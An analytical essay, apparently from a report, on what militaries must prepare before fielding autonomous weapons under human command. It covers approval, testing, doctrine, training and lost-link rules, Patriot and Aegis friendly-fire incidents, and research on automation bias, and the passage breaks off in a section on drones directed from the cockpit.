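# Military readiness and the timing of autonomous weapons under human command

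## What must be ready besides the technology

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, dates from the early 1990s, and some warships and missile batteries could already fire on incoming missiles automatically before then. Since then, better image recognition and cheap processors have given small drones some of the same abilities.

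Armed forces that buy these weapons generally want to use them under human command, meaning that a person with authority decides when, where and against what the weapon may act, and answers for the result. Besides a working machine, this requires approving the weapon, testing it with ordinary troops, assigning it to a unit, writing down how the unit should fight with it, training the operators, finding radio frequencies and settling the rules for opening fire.

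A weapon is fielded when troops receive it with permission to use it. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as distinct from tests, exercises or experiments. This can happen years after a first successful flight. The US Navy signed a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for reconnaissance and targeting, in 2012. The helicopter first flew in 2013 but was not cleared to operate until 2019, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Some of those six years went into further engineering, but a good part went into safety and operational assessment.

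Even when a weapon works, other factors help decide when troops may use it under human control, and those factors depend partly on how much the weapon does alone.

### Who selects the target

The Pentagon classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it then tracks them, times the shot and guides itself to them. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop before it does unacceptable harm.

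Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must act before each attack can go ahead, or "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is loose because a fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous if a person picked its target, even though nobody approves or supervises the attack after launch. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that Pentagon policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". The official standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",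 and the Pentagon deliberately leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on orders as well as engineering. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that, by his account, a drone that could be an autonomous weapon is used as a semi-autonomous one. A military can therefore field a capable weapon in semi-autonomous mode while it prepares to use it autonomously. A weapon that it intends to use only in semi-autonomous mode does not need the extra approval from senior officials that many autonomous weapons require.

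Some analysts would define "the weapon" much more broadly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Targeting software far from any warhead would then fall under the same rules, and there would be more to test and approve before fielding.

### When the link fails

A human command link lets a person approve, redirect or stop a weapon. It has two parts, authority and communications, and either can fail while the other holds. Some Ukrainian units steer drones through a fibre-optic cable because the enemy can jam radio. The cable protects communications, but someone must still decide whether the pilot may attack without asking a superior. Conversely, a commander with full authority may be unable to reach the drone. Engineers can work on communications, but commanders and lawyers have to settle authority,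 and they have to do it before the fighting starts if they expect communications to fail.

Suppose an operator launches an armed drone at noon and marks a target at 12:18. The drone's link to the operator drops at 12:20, and the drone could strike at 12:30. Its next action depends on the instructions someone gave it before the link dropped.

A drone that loses contact could return to base. It then attacks nothing without a live human decision, but a commander has accepted beforehand that jamming alone can end the mission. The drone could also circle until contact resumes. The decision to strike stays open for as long as the fuel lasts, and someone must have fixed in advance where the drone may circle and for how long.

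The weapon could also continue toward the target the operator marked. The last human decision would then date from 12:18, twelve minutes before impact, and nobody could respond to an ambulance that pulls up at 12:25. Many weapons already work this way. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that carries a warhead and crashes into its target, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, according to Just Security.

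Finally, the drone could choose a target within set limits. The last human decision would then have been made before noon, and it would cover a type of target and an area, not a particular vehicle. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, lists what a commander would have to specify before such a launch: permitted targets, prohibited actions, geographic boundaries, time limits, the conditions for aborting, and a plan for lost communications. In the essay's example, a commander lets the machines strike armoured vehicles moving in a defined corridor but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Confirmation requires a working link, so the commander also has to decide in advance what the machines do in those areas if the link is lost.

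Each step down this list moves more of the human decision to an earlier moment. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this is appropriate, since a person exercises judgement by authorising force before the weapon is deployed. Militaries have long used missiles this way, but an early decision rests on old information. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation seen twenty minutes before. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The formation qualified as a "specific target group", which under the directive means a discrete group, such as one flight of aircraft, and excludes a whole class, such as all tanks of one model. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. If it does, its task has changed from "continue against an approved target" to "choose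 a target".

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting and engaging targets that nobody had previously selected if it lost communications. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but its definition of an autonomous weapon has much the same effect, because it covers any weapon meant to pick new targets after losing its link. The department also requires designs that keep an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and that otherwise break it off or get further input from the operator.

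The instruction a drone follows when it loses its control link greatly affects what a military must have ready. If the drone returns home when jammed, it needs only a competent pilot and a landing site. Letting it search for targets on its own requires staff who can turn a commander's intent into exact limits, tests that show the drone stays within them, and rules of engagement (orders that say when, where and against whom troops may use force) written to cover machines.

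### The work that runs beside engineering

This preparation runs along several tracks at once, with different people in charge of each.

Lawyers must review every new weapon for consistency with the law of war, and certain autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. These requirements can change while a weapon is being developed. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) describes a memo of 5 November in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo replaced a version only weeks old, and one of its corrections changed the office that completed legal reviews should go through. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered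 an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year, so a weapon that takes five years to develop could be subject to several versions of the directive.

Testing has to show that a weapon is effective and safe when its likely users operate it. US law requires field tests under realistic combat conditions with typical military users, and Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing takes 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons. He argues that the pace of human evaluators delays validation as much as the technology does. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent. Testing will take longer if the remaining staff run the same tests, and will get shorter only if they run fewer.

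Doctrine, the official account of how forces should fight, changes slowly, almost by design. Revising the Pentagon's core doctrine normally takes at least 15 months, and often much longer, according to *The Autonomous Battlefield*. The 2006 counterinsurgency manual was the exception, taking ten months during a war that was going badly. As of March 2026 the US military had no joint doctrine for formations of autonomous weapons. The essay suggests letting commanders in a theatre issue provisional guidance, which their units can test and correct before formal doctrine is published. The weapons also need units that can own, store and repair them and have people to spare for them, but existing units developed around crewed vehicles and aircraft.

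Training time depends on the system. Soldiers who operate the US Army's larger drones train for at least a year before flying real missions, whereas the Army's new course for small lethal drones lasts three weeks, according to Steckler. The course runs six times a year, so if the Army spaces the sessions evenly, a soldier who misses one waits about two months for the next. Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective at the front with a first-person-view drone, the small kind that a pilot steers through its camera. The schedule must also include time for commanders to learn the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes the Pentagon directive's requirement that both operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations of the system's autonomy" in realistic conditions.

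Networks and radio spectrum get less attention than they deserve. Signals officers have to share out frequencies among friendly drones while keeping them clear of friendly jammers, and air controllers have to keep the drones away from helicopters and artillery shells. Air controllers still work largely by human procedure, which Steckler thinks is ill-suited to a sky full of drones. He also says that the rules of engagement autonomous weapons need do not yet exist. Troops who come under fire can normally shoot back in self-defence without clearance, but nobody has settled whether an unmanned weapon, such as an armed autonomous vehicle on patrol with a unit, can act in self-defence.

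### Why the slowest track sets the date

If troops may use a weapon only when every track is complete, the fielding date is the date the last track finishes. Finishing the other tracks sooner does not bring that date forward.

The tracks also depend on one another, so the longest chain of dependent steps determines how soon a weapon can be ready. Instructors cannot teach tactics until someone has written them. Testers need typical users, who need some training first. For weapons that go through senior review, officials cannot approve fielding until they verify that doctrine, training and controls have been shown to work.

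Suppose a hypothetical programme has finished its engineering and starts the remaining work at the same time. Testing takes 10 months, radio networks 8, rules of engagement 6 and doctrine 15. Training takes another 3 months once the doctrine exists, and final approval takes 2 months after everything else. The weapon therefore reaches the troops after 15 + 3 + 2 = 20 months. Halving the testing time would not change that date, but writing the doctrine in ten months, as was done for the counterinsurgency manual, would bring it forward to month 15.

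Militaries do field weapons with a track unfinished, but the delay then tends to reappear later. During the fighting between the US Navy and the Houthis in Yemen in 2024, the captain of a warship put off installing an available AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler. Testing can also fall short. Steckler attributes the poor performance of American Switchblade drones in Ukraine to early tests that had not prepared them for the jamming there. A weapon can therefore enter useful service, and begin to affect an enemy, well after its announced date.

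### Two theories of adoption

The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives a more general account of why organisations take so long. His adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, holds that how quickly a military adopts an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much organisational change it requires. Adding a better missile to an existing aircraft might be expensive but require almost no organisational change. Many states might be able to afford a force of cheap autonomous drones, but they would still need new units, new careers and officers willing to give up the aircraft they trained on. Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office responsible for Directive 3000.09.

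In *Understanding How to Scale and Accelerate the Adoption of RAS* (robotic and autonomous systems), a study for the Australian Army, Wyatt, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) give reason to doubt the half of the theory that concerns money. The United States spent more on AI-related research in 2018 than Indonesia spent on its entire defence budget. Yet neither the United States nor China had fielded fully autonomous robotic weapons at scale, while states with fewer resources had deployed forerunners such as remotely operated systems. Wyatt and colleagues conclude that the failures are explained not by a lack of resources but by militaries underestimating the complexity of the organisation into which the new weapon must fit. This strengthens the organisational half of the theory. They build on adoption capacity, but also weigh the threats a state faces and how its public feels about such weapons.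 Those additions seem right, because a country under attack will reorganise faster than a safe one with the same budget.

Jeffrey Ding's "innovation fallacy", as Steckler summarises it, is the belief that inventing a technology is enough to give a state a military advantage. Ding argues that a transformative advantage depends on the state's capacity to diffuse the technology, or spread it widely through its forces. An army gains little from the best drone software in the world if only a few of its units know how to use it.

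A military can only spread what somebody can build. Chinese drones make up 90 per cent of the US commercial market. The United States limits the use of Chinese components in its weapons, although many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese-made motors, batteries and controllers. Steckler quotes one drone manufacturer who says that, because of those limits, components make building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". An army with perfect doctrine and eager, well-trained operators would still be short of drones. Steckler builds on Ding and does not present this as a rebuttal, and factories could be counted as part of a state's capacity to diffuse technology. But using one term for factories, training and doctrine makes it harder to identify which of them is causing the delay, so it helps to separate them when estimating when a particular weapon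 will be fielded.

### Eight barriers, and what war would do to them

In an August 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists eight barriers to the spread of AI through the US military, using autonomous drones as his case study. He also considers what would happen to those barriers in a total war against a peer such as China.

| Barrier | What it covers | Likely effect of a major war |
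|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Recognising targets, navigating and computing on small drones | More money and talent; the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Attachment to familiar platforms and tactics | Resistance at first, then surrender to events |
| Bureaucratic processes | Requirements, contracts and purchasing rules | Much faster |
| Political obstacles | Budget fights, lobbying for old systems, public opposition | Among the first to fall |
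| Industrial challenges | Factories, labour costs and foreign parts | Higher output, but missing parts stay missing |
| Testing and evaluation | Proof that systems are safe and effective | Faster, down to some minimum standard |
| Integration complexities | Units, training, airspace, spectrum and logistics | Still hard, whatever the urgency |
| Oversight constraints | Human decisions needed to carry out a mission | Some approvals faster; commanders keep authority |

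Five of the eight barriers (culture, bureaucracy, testing, integration and oversight) lie mainly inside the defence establishment. He claims that a major war would lower most of the barriers but not all. Those that remain include the need to train and reorganise the force, so he thinks the military's preparations before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise once fighting starts.

The evidence for this comes from historical analogy and interviews, and it is stronger for some rows of the table than others. Ukraine cut the time it takes to test and approve unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which shows how fast a threatened state can complete paperwork. But it did this mostly for cheap, human-piloted drones that a unit can discard if they perform poorly. Training has been harder to speed up. The United States agreed to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine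 in May 2023, and top Ukrainian pilots began training soon after. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and several more months passed before they made a real difference. Haste can also make equipment unreliable. The American B-29 bomber was rushed into production in the Second World War, and more were lost to engine trouble than to the enemy.

Oversight is the barrier that bears most directly on human control, and some simple arithmetic shows how it works.

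### How many weapons, and how many approvers

Start with one operator and several drones. Each drone runs alone for a while (its unattended time) and then needs the operator for a while (its attention time). In one full cycle, the operator can attend to as many drones as there are attention times in the cycle:

span = (unattended time + attention time) ÷ attention time = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

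The "plus one" is the drone that the operator is dealing with while the others fly alone.

Suppose a drone flies unattended for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. The operator's span is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 drones. If headquarters then requires the operator to study and approve a target in each cycle, which adds 2 minutes, the span falls to 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4, even though the drone hasn't changed. A unit with 40 drones now needs ten operators instead of four, and the extra six must be trained. The formula also overestimates the span, because it assumes that drones need attention one at a time and that the operator switches between them instantly.

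The same reasoning applies to the people who approve attacks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a headquarters receives 60 requests an hour and that each takes an approver 5 minutes. That is 300 minutes of work every hour, so the headquarters needs at least 5 approvers. If each request takes only 1 minute, one approver can handle all 60, but has no time to rest or ask a question, and may start to accept whatever the machine proposes, a habit known as automation bias.

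One approver is also too few because requests arrive at random. An approver who is busy every minute never catches up after a rush, so the queue keeps growing. Under the standard textbook assumptions of random arrivals and variable handling times, if an approver averages 1 minute per request and receives 48 an hour, requests wait an average of about 4 minutes before the approver looks at them. At 54 an hour, the average wait is 9 minutes.

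Staff time, the minutes an approver spends on a request, is different from waiting time, the minutes the crew spends without an answer. The figures pilots report from real wars are waiting times. Steckler gives waits for clearance to engage of five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. At 60 requests an hour, 60 would be pending at any moment if every request waited the full hour, and five would be pending if each waited five minutes. The hour-long wait does not mean that 60 approvers are needed, because the formula above uses staff time.

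Steckler attributes the difference mostly to authority. Ground commanders grant clearance fairly quickly where the rules are permissive and slowly where they are restrictive. Extra staff can shorten a wait caused by a queue, but not this kind, because the request still has to satisfy the same rules. A commander can shorten it without new technology by changing the rules or letting a more junior officer decide. An hour's wait is a nuisance for a crewed aircraft with plenty of fuel and a good radio, but a drone that will lose its link in ten minutes cannot wait that long, so its commander must either approve the strike before launch or do without it.

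## Patriot and Aegis air defences under human supervision

Air defence crews had little time to get approval to fire long before small drones existed. A short-range ballistic missile can land before an officer finishes checking with headquarters, and a large salvo can include more missiles than the crew can assess individually. Two American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, therefore have modes in which the computer fires unless somebody stops it. A Patriot battery protects troops and bases on land with a radar, a control station and several launchers. Aegis connects the radars, computers and missiles on cruisers and destroyers. Both date from the early 1980s, so they provide one of the longest records of people supervising autonomous weapons.

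### From radar contact to missile

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot for the US Army. In his account, an engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radars, so they threaten the battery itself. The system also sends an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with the right code.

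The crew then considers whether the object is hostile, using any information from other units, and applies the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight. Commanders can also keep the launchers on standby, which prevents any launch until someone switches them to ready.

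Aegis works in much the same way, as Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, show by comparing the two.

| Step | Patriot | Aegis | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying by hand | Operator labels each radar track | Sailors label each radar track | Decide whether it is a friend, unknown or hostile |
| Identifying by computer | Automatic identification mode | Identification "doctrine" | Check the computer's label |
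| Proposing a target | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" doctrine | Order the shot |
| Firing | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine | Halt the engagement |

In Aegis, "doctrine" means a set of rules in the ship's computer that the captain has approved in advance. One rule can send IFF queries to every aircraft in a certain area, and another can remove false tracks caused by weather. The crew can activate these rules separately or together, so a captain can let the computer identify aircraft while sailors keep the decision to fire. Patriot is less flexible. Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's logic.

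### How automatic fire became Patriot's default

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer could run the battle because nearly anything it detected there would be an enemy warhead, and because in a nuclear war a mistaken launch was a small risk by comparison. Patriot operates in lower and much busier airspace. Studies that Hawley took part in before the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 suggested that the automatic logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The Army's first guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

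In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Upgrades had given the system a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, which move too fast for an operator to manage each step. Analysts still dispute how many Scuds the crews hit, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army nevertheless came home confident in the system, and then assigned less experienced crews and gave them less training. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

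Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. Twelve years later, a warrant officer who had helped investigate Patriot's accidents in Iraq told him the paper had predicted all of them. Patriot crews were permitted to use the automatic mode well before they received the training needed to supervise it.

### March and April 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. In *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence traced the error to several faults that happened to coincide.

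The Tornado's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered models from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The battery sent an encrypted IFF query and got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's IFF had lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

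The battery also had poor communications because its equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. British investigators thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Despite its limited communications, the crew still had authority to fire in self-defence. It complied with the rules of engagement, which the investigators found too weak to protect a friendly aircraft in this situation. They also criticised the crew's training, which had taught it to react quickly and trust the system but had not focused on recognising false alarms.

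In the second incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery's radar, believing it belonged to an enemy missile site. Nobody died. The pilot evidently could not recognise a friendly battery any more reliably than the batteries could recognise friendly aircraft.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that there would be a second check before any launch, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the computers were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent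 ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Commanders had required a human decision to prevent this. The safeguard failed because the person deciding either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

The official findings on blame are hard to reconcile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that, according to a military summary, two batteries had misidentified the jet and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The summary and Hawley could both be right, since soldiers can break a written procedure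 while following habits learned in training. The summary did not specify which procedures were violated, so outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the whole campaign and judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The United States and four allies deployed about 60 batteries, which engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did.

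The board identified three main shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Air defence units shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

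Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of them, or roughly one in 20,000, though the risk was higher for flights that came near a battery. Patriot fired on only eleven targets, nine missiles and these two aircraft, so 18 per cent of its targets were friendly. If Iraq had launched 200 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 1 per cent. A crew that trusts the computer without question therefore takes a much greater risk on a quiet day than during a barrage, even though the computer is equally good on both.

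No single default mode is therefore right for every war, and somebody has to choose again as conditions change. The board recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also expected future crews to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, and they would then need both the speed of automatic fire and the caution of manual control within the same few minutes.

Meanwhile, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, had responded more bluntly to White's death. It barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order effectively stopped troops from using Patriot for its main job, even though the hardware had not changed and had just intercepted nine missiles. By luck, no more missiles came. According to Hawley, similar restrictions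 still applied in 2017.

### Why supervision takes more skill

Hawley argues that the more a machine does, the more its operator usually needs to know, contrary to what many people assume. Operators who aim and fire by hand practise all day and know what is going on, while supervisors mostly watch. Supervisors have more indicators to monitor than a manual operator and less to do about them, so their attention drifts and their skills fade. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When something goes wrong, supervisors have to work out what the computer is doing, and why, before they can correct it.

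Supervisors therefore need a deep understanding of how the system reaches its conclusions, and experience of difficult cases that it gets wrong. Before 2003, the Army mostly gave its crews rote drills, and considered them ready to join the operational rotation if they succeeded in these drills. Hawley thinks this training made the crews brittle in the same way as the software. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

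After 2003, the Army added oversight to engagement decisions. It now teaches trainees to question the computer's classifications and uses scenarios like the Iraq incidents in training. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and normal personnel rotation still moved soldiers to other posts before they became truly proficient. Similar errors kept appearing in operational tests when events did not go as scripted. Hawley contrasts Patriot units with nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks, which have stayed highly reliable in dangerous work, partly by building cultures that put them at odds with the rest of their service. An air defence commander could not do the same unless the Army changed how it assigns people, which is far beyond a commander's control.

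Hawley's evidence is long experience and a warning that came true, which is impressive but is not a controlled comparison of well-trained and badly trained crews. His call for more expertise is also in tension with his view that people are very poor at sustained monitoring and that it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system. If he is right about that, training can prevent only some errors. Preventing the rest requires measures that don't depend on an alert operator, such as safe corridors, working IFF and narrower criteria for what counts as a missile.

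### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, which worried Hawley, takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from a human or an AI described as either more or less competent. They registered their predictions beforehand and compared how readily people relied on the advice with how much they already knew about AI.

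People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the described competence of the adviser.

If soldiers follow the same curve, a short familiarisation course could leave them at its worst point, comfortable enough to trust the system without knowing enough to doubt it. The experiment cannot establish this because its participants were members of the public answering a survey, without a crew around them or a possible incoming missile. The researchers could randomly assign the source of the advice but not people's knowledge of AI, and people who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in education and much else. The curve therefore does not prove that teaching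 a particular operator more about AI would make them more careful.

Research on professionals is mixed too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical paper, cites a study of mammogram reading in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and 1998 work by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. These findings are compatible if experience helps people to reject bad advice but also makes them relax when no alarm sounds. In an air defence crew, experience would then help to prevent accidents caused by following bad advice, but not those caused by missing a problem the system hadn't flagged.

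### The Navy's practice

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that organisations can create automation bias or reduce it. In their guidance and training, the Army favoured the computer's judgement, while the Navy favoured its sailors' judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that IFF equipment might malfunction and described their training as never-ending.

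The contrast is real but easy to overstate. The same manual required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it sent no correct IFF reply. An Aegis crew following this rule in Kuwait, with a minute to decide and a Tornado approaching without replying, might well have fired too. If Hawley is right that Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few ways to intervene, some of what looks like the Army's culture came from the design of its equipment. A ship can also carry a room full of specialists to check one another, which is harder for a battery in the desert. Part of the Navy's caution therefore depends on staffing, and any service that wants to copy it would have to find and train the people.

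Human judgement also failed to prevent the worst accident in the history of Aegis. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The crew, however, reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the Stark, a year earlier.

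Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of bias against automation. That may go too far, since the crew seem to have misread their screens under stress rather than read them correctly and disbelieved them. Either way, people made the decision, and the system's information was more accurate than theirs. Humans approved this shot, so requiring human approval for each shot would not have saved the airliner.

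### The Gettysburg, 2024

A more recent accident shows how quickly even the Navy's safeguards can weaken. Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected in time. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

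In U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), investigators blamed too little joint training, weak cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, where subordinates did not challenge the captain's mistake firmly enough. The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but took no part in planning that day's strikes, and it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. An official quoted in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) complained that the ships' joint training had meant working down a list, with no chance to try something else when a procedure did not work.

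The Defense Science Board's report had described similar equipment problems. The cruiser's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share what they detect, had gone down for about three hours that evening. Sailors believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and labelled the two jets "unknown".

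The engagement was also hard to stop. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but for almost five minutes the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire. Supervisors can only stop a weapon if they know what it is doing, and the people with authority to stop the cruiser were still working out what it was shooting at.

The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain the following month. Investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given the information available, but accepted that some of its causes were beyond the captain's control. The Navy also found that the IFF fault affected Aegis ships across the fleet, and spent more than $55 million correcting this and other software problems.

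### The captain who put off an update

During the same 2024 campaign against the Houthis, another warship's captain delayed the AI-based software update mentioned earlier. Steckler cites this as an example of how a lack of doctrine and training erodes trust when a commander has to decide. The account comes from an interview with one unnamed Navy officer, and Steckler does not say what the software did, how long the delay lasted or whether it affected the fighting.

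There is a good case for letting a captain decide that a ship and its crew are not ready for a new automated tool. Hawley advises anyone adopting an automated system to expect surprises and a period of debugging, and both are dangerous on a ship under missile attack. Even highly trained operators can be surprised by software they have not practised with. Boeing added a flight-control program to its 737 Max without properly explaining it to pilots, and 346 people died in two crashes. The captain is responsible for the ship and its crew, and judging whether they are ready is part of human command.

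But keeping the old software could also be risky. The Gettysburg's troubles came from software that was already installed, and a captain who refuses every update in wartime also refuses the repairs. The captain had to weigh faults that the crew knew how to work around against faults that nobody on board had yet seen.

From the little that is known, the captain's decision looks sound, but the situation that led to it looks like a failure of readiness. The Navy had an update available for a ship in combat before it had given the captain enough reason to trust the software. If a trial on another ship or a week's training in port would have changed the captain's mind, the Navy could have avoided the delay before the ship sailed. Better preparation would have made no difference if the captain would have refused any new software while under missile attack, and the update would have had to wait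 for a lull in the fighting. The first possibility is more likely because the captain was uncertain about using the AI in combat.

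## Drones commanded from the cockpit

Patriot and Aegis crews work full-time supervising their weapons from consoles. The US Army and Air Force have also tried giving command of drones to people already flying an aircraft. A pilot close to the fighting can direct a drone without passing messages through a distant headquarters, but has two aircraft to think about. The Army spent about ten years pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones and gave up in 2025. The Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct jet-powered drones, and ordered the first production models in June 2026.

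### Task Force ODIN

The Army's effort began well. In Iraq in 2006, Task Force ODIN (Observe, Detect, Identify, and Neutralize) flew armed and unarmed drones alongside Apaches to find roadside bombs and important enemy fighters. In Steckler's *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (2026), A.T. Ball, the colonel who commanded the aviation brigade, says missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked as a team. Steckler explains that success meant killing the enemy with no American casualties.

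At best, failures fell from 20 to 5 in every 100 missions. But Ball was describing his own brigade many years later, and Steckler reports no count of missions. Under this definition, a patrol that found nobody would count as a failure, so the drones may have raised the success rate partly by preventing wasted Apache flights.

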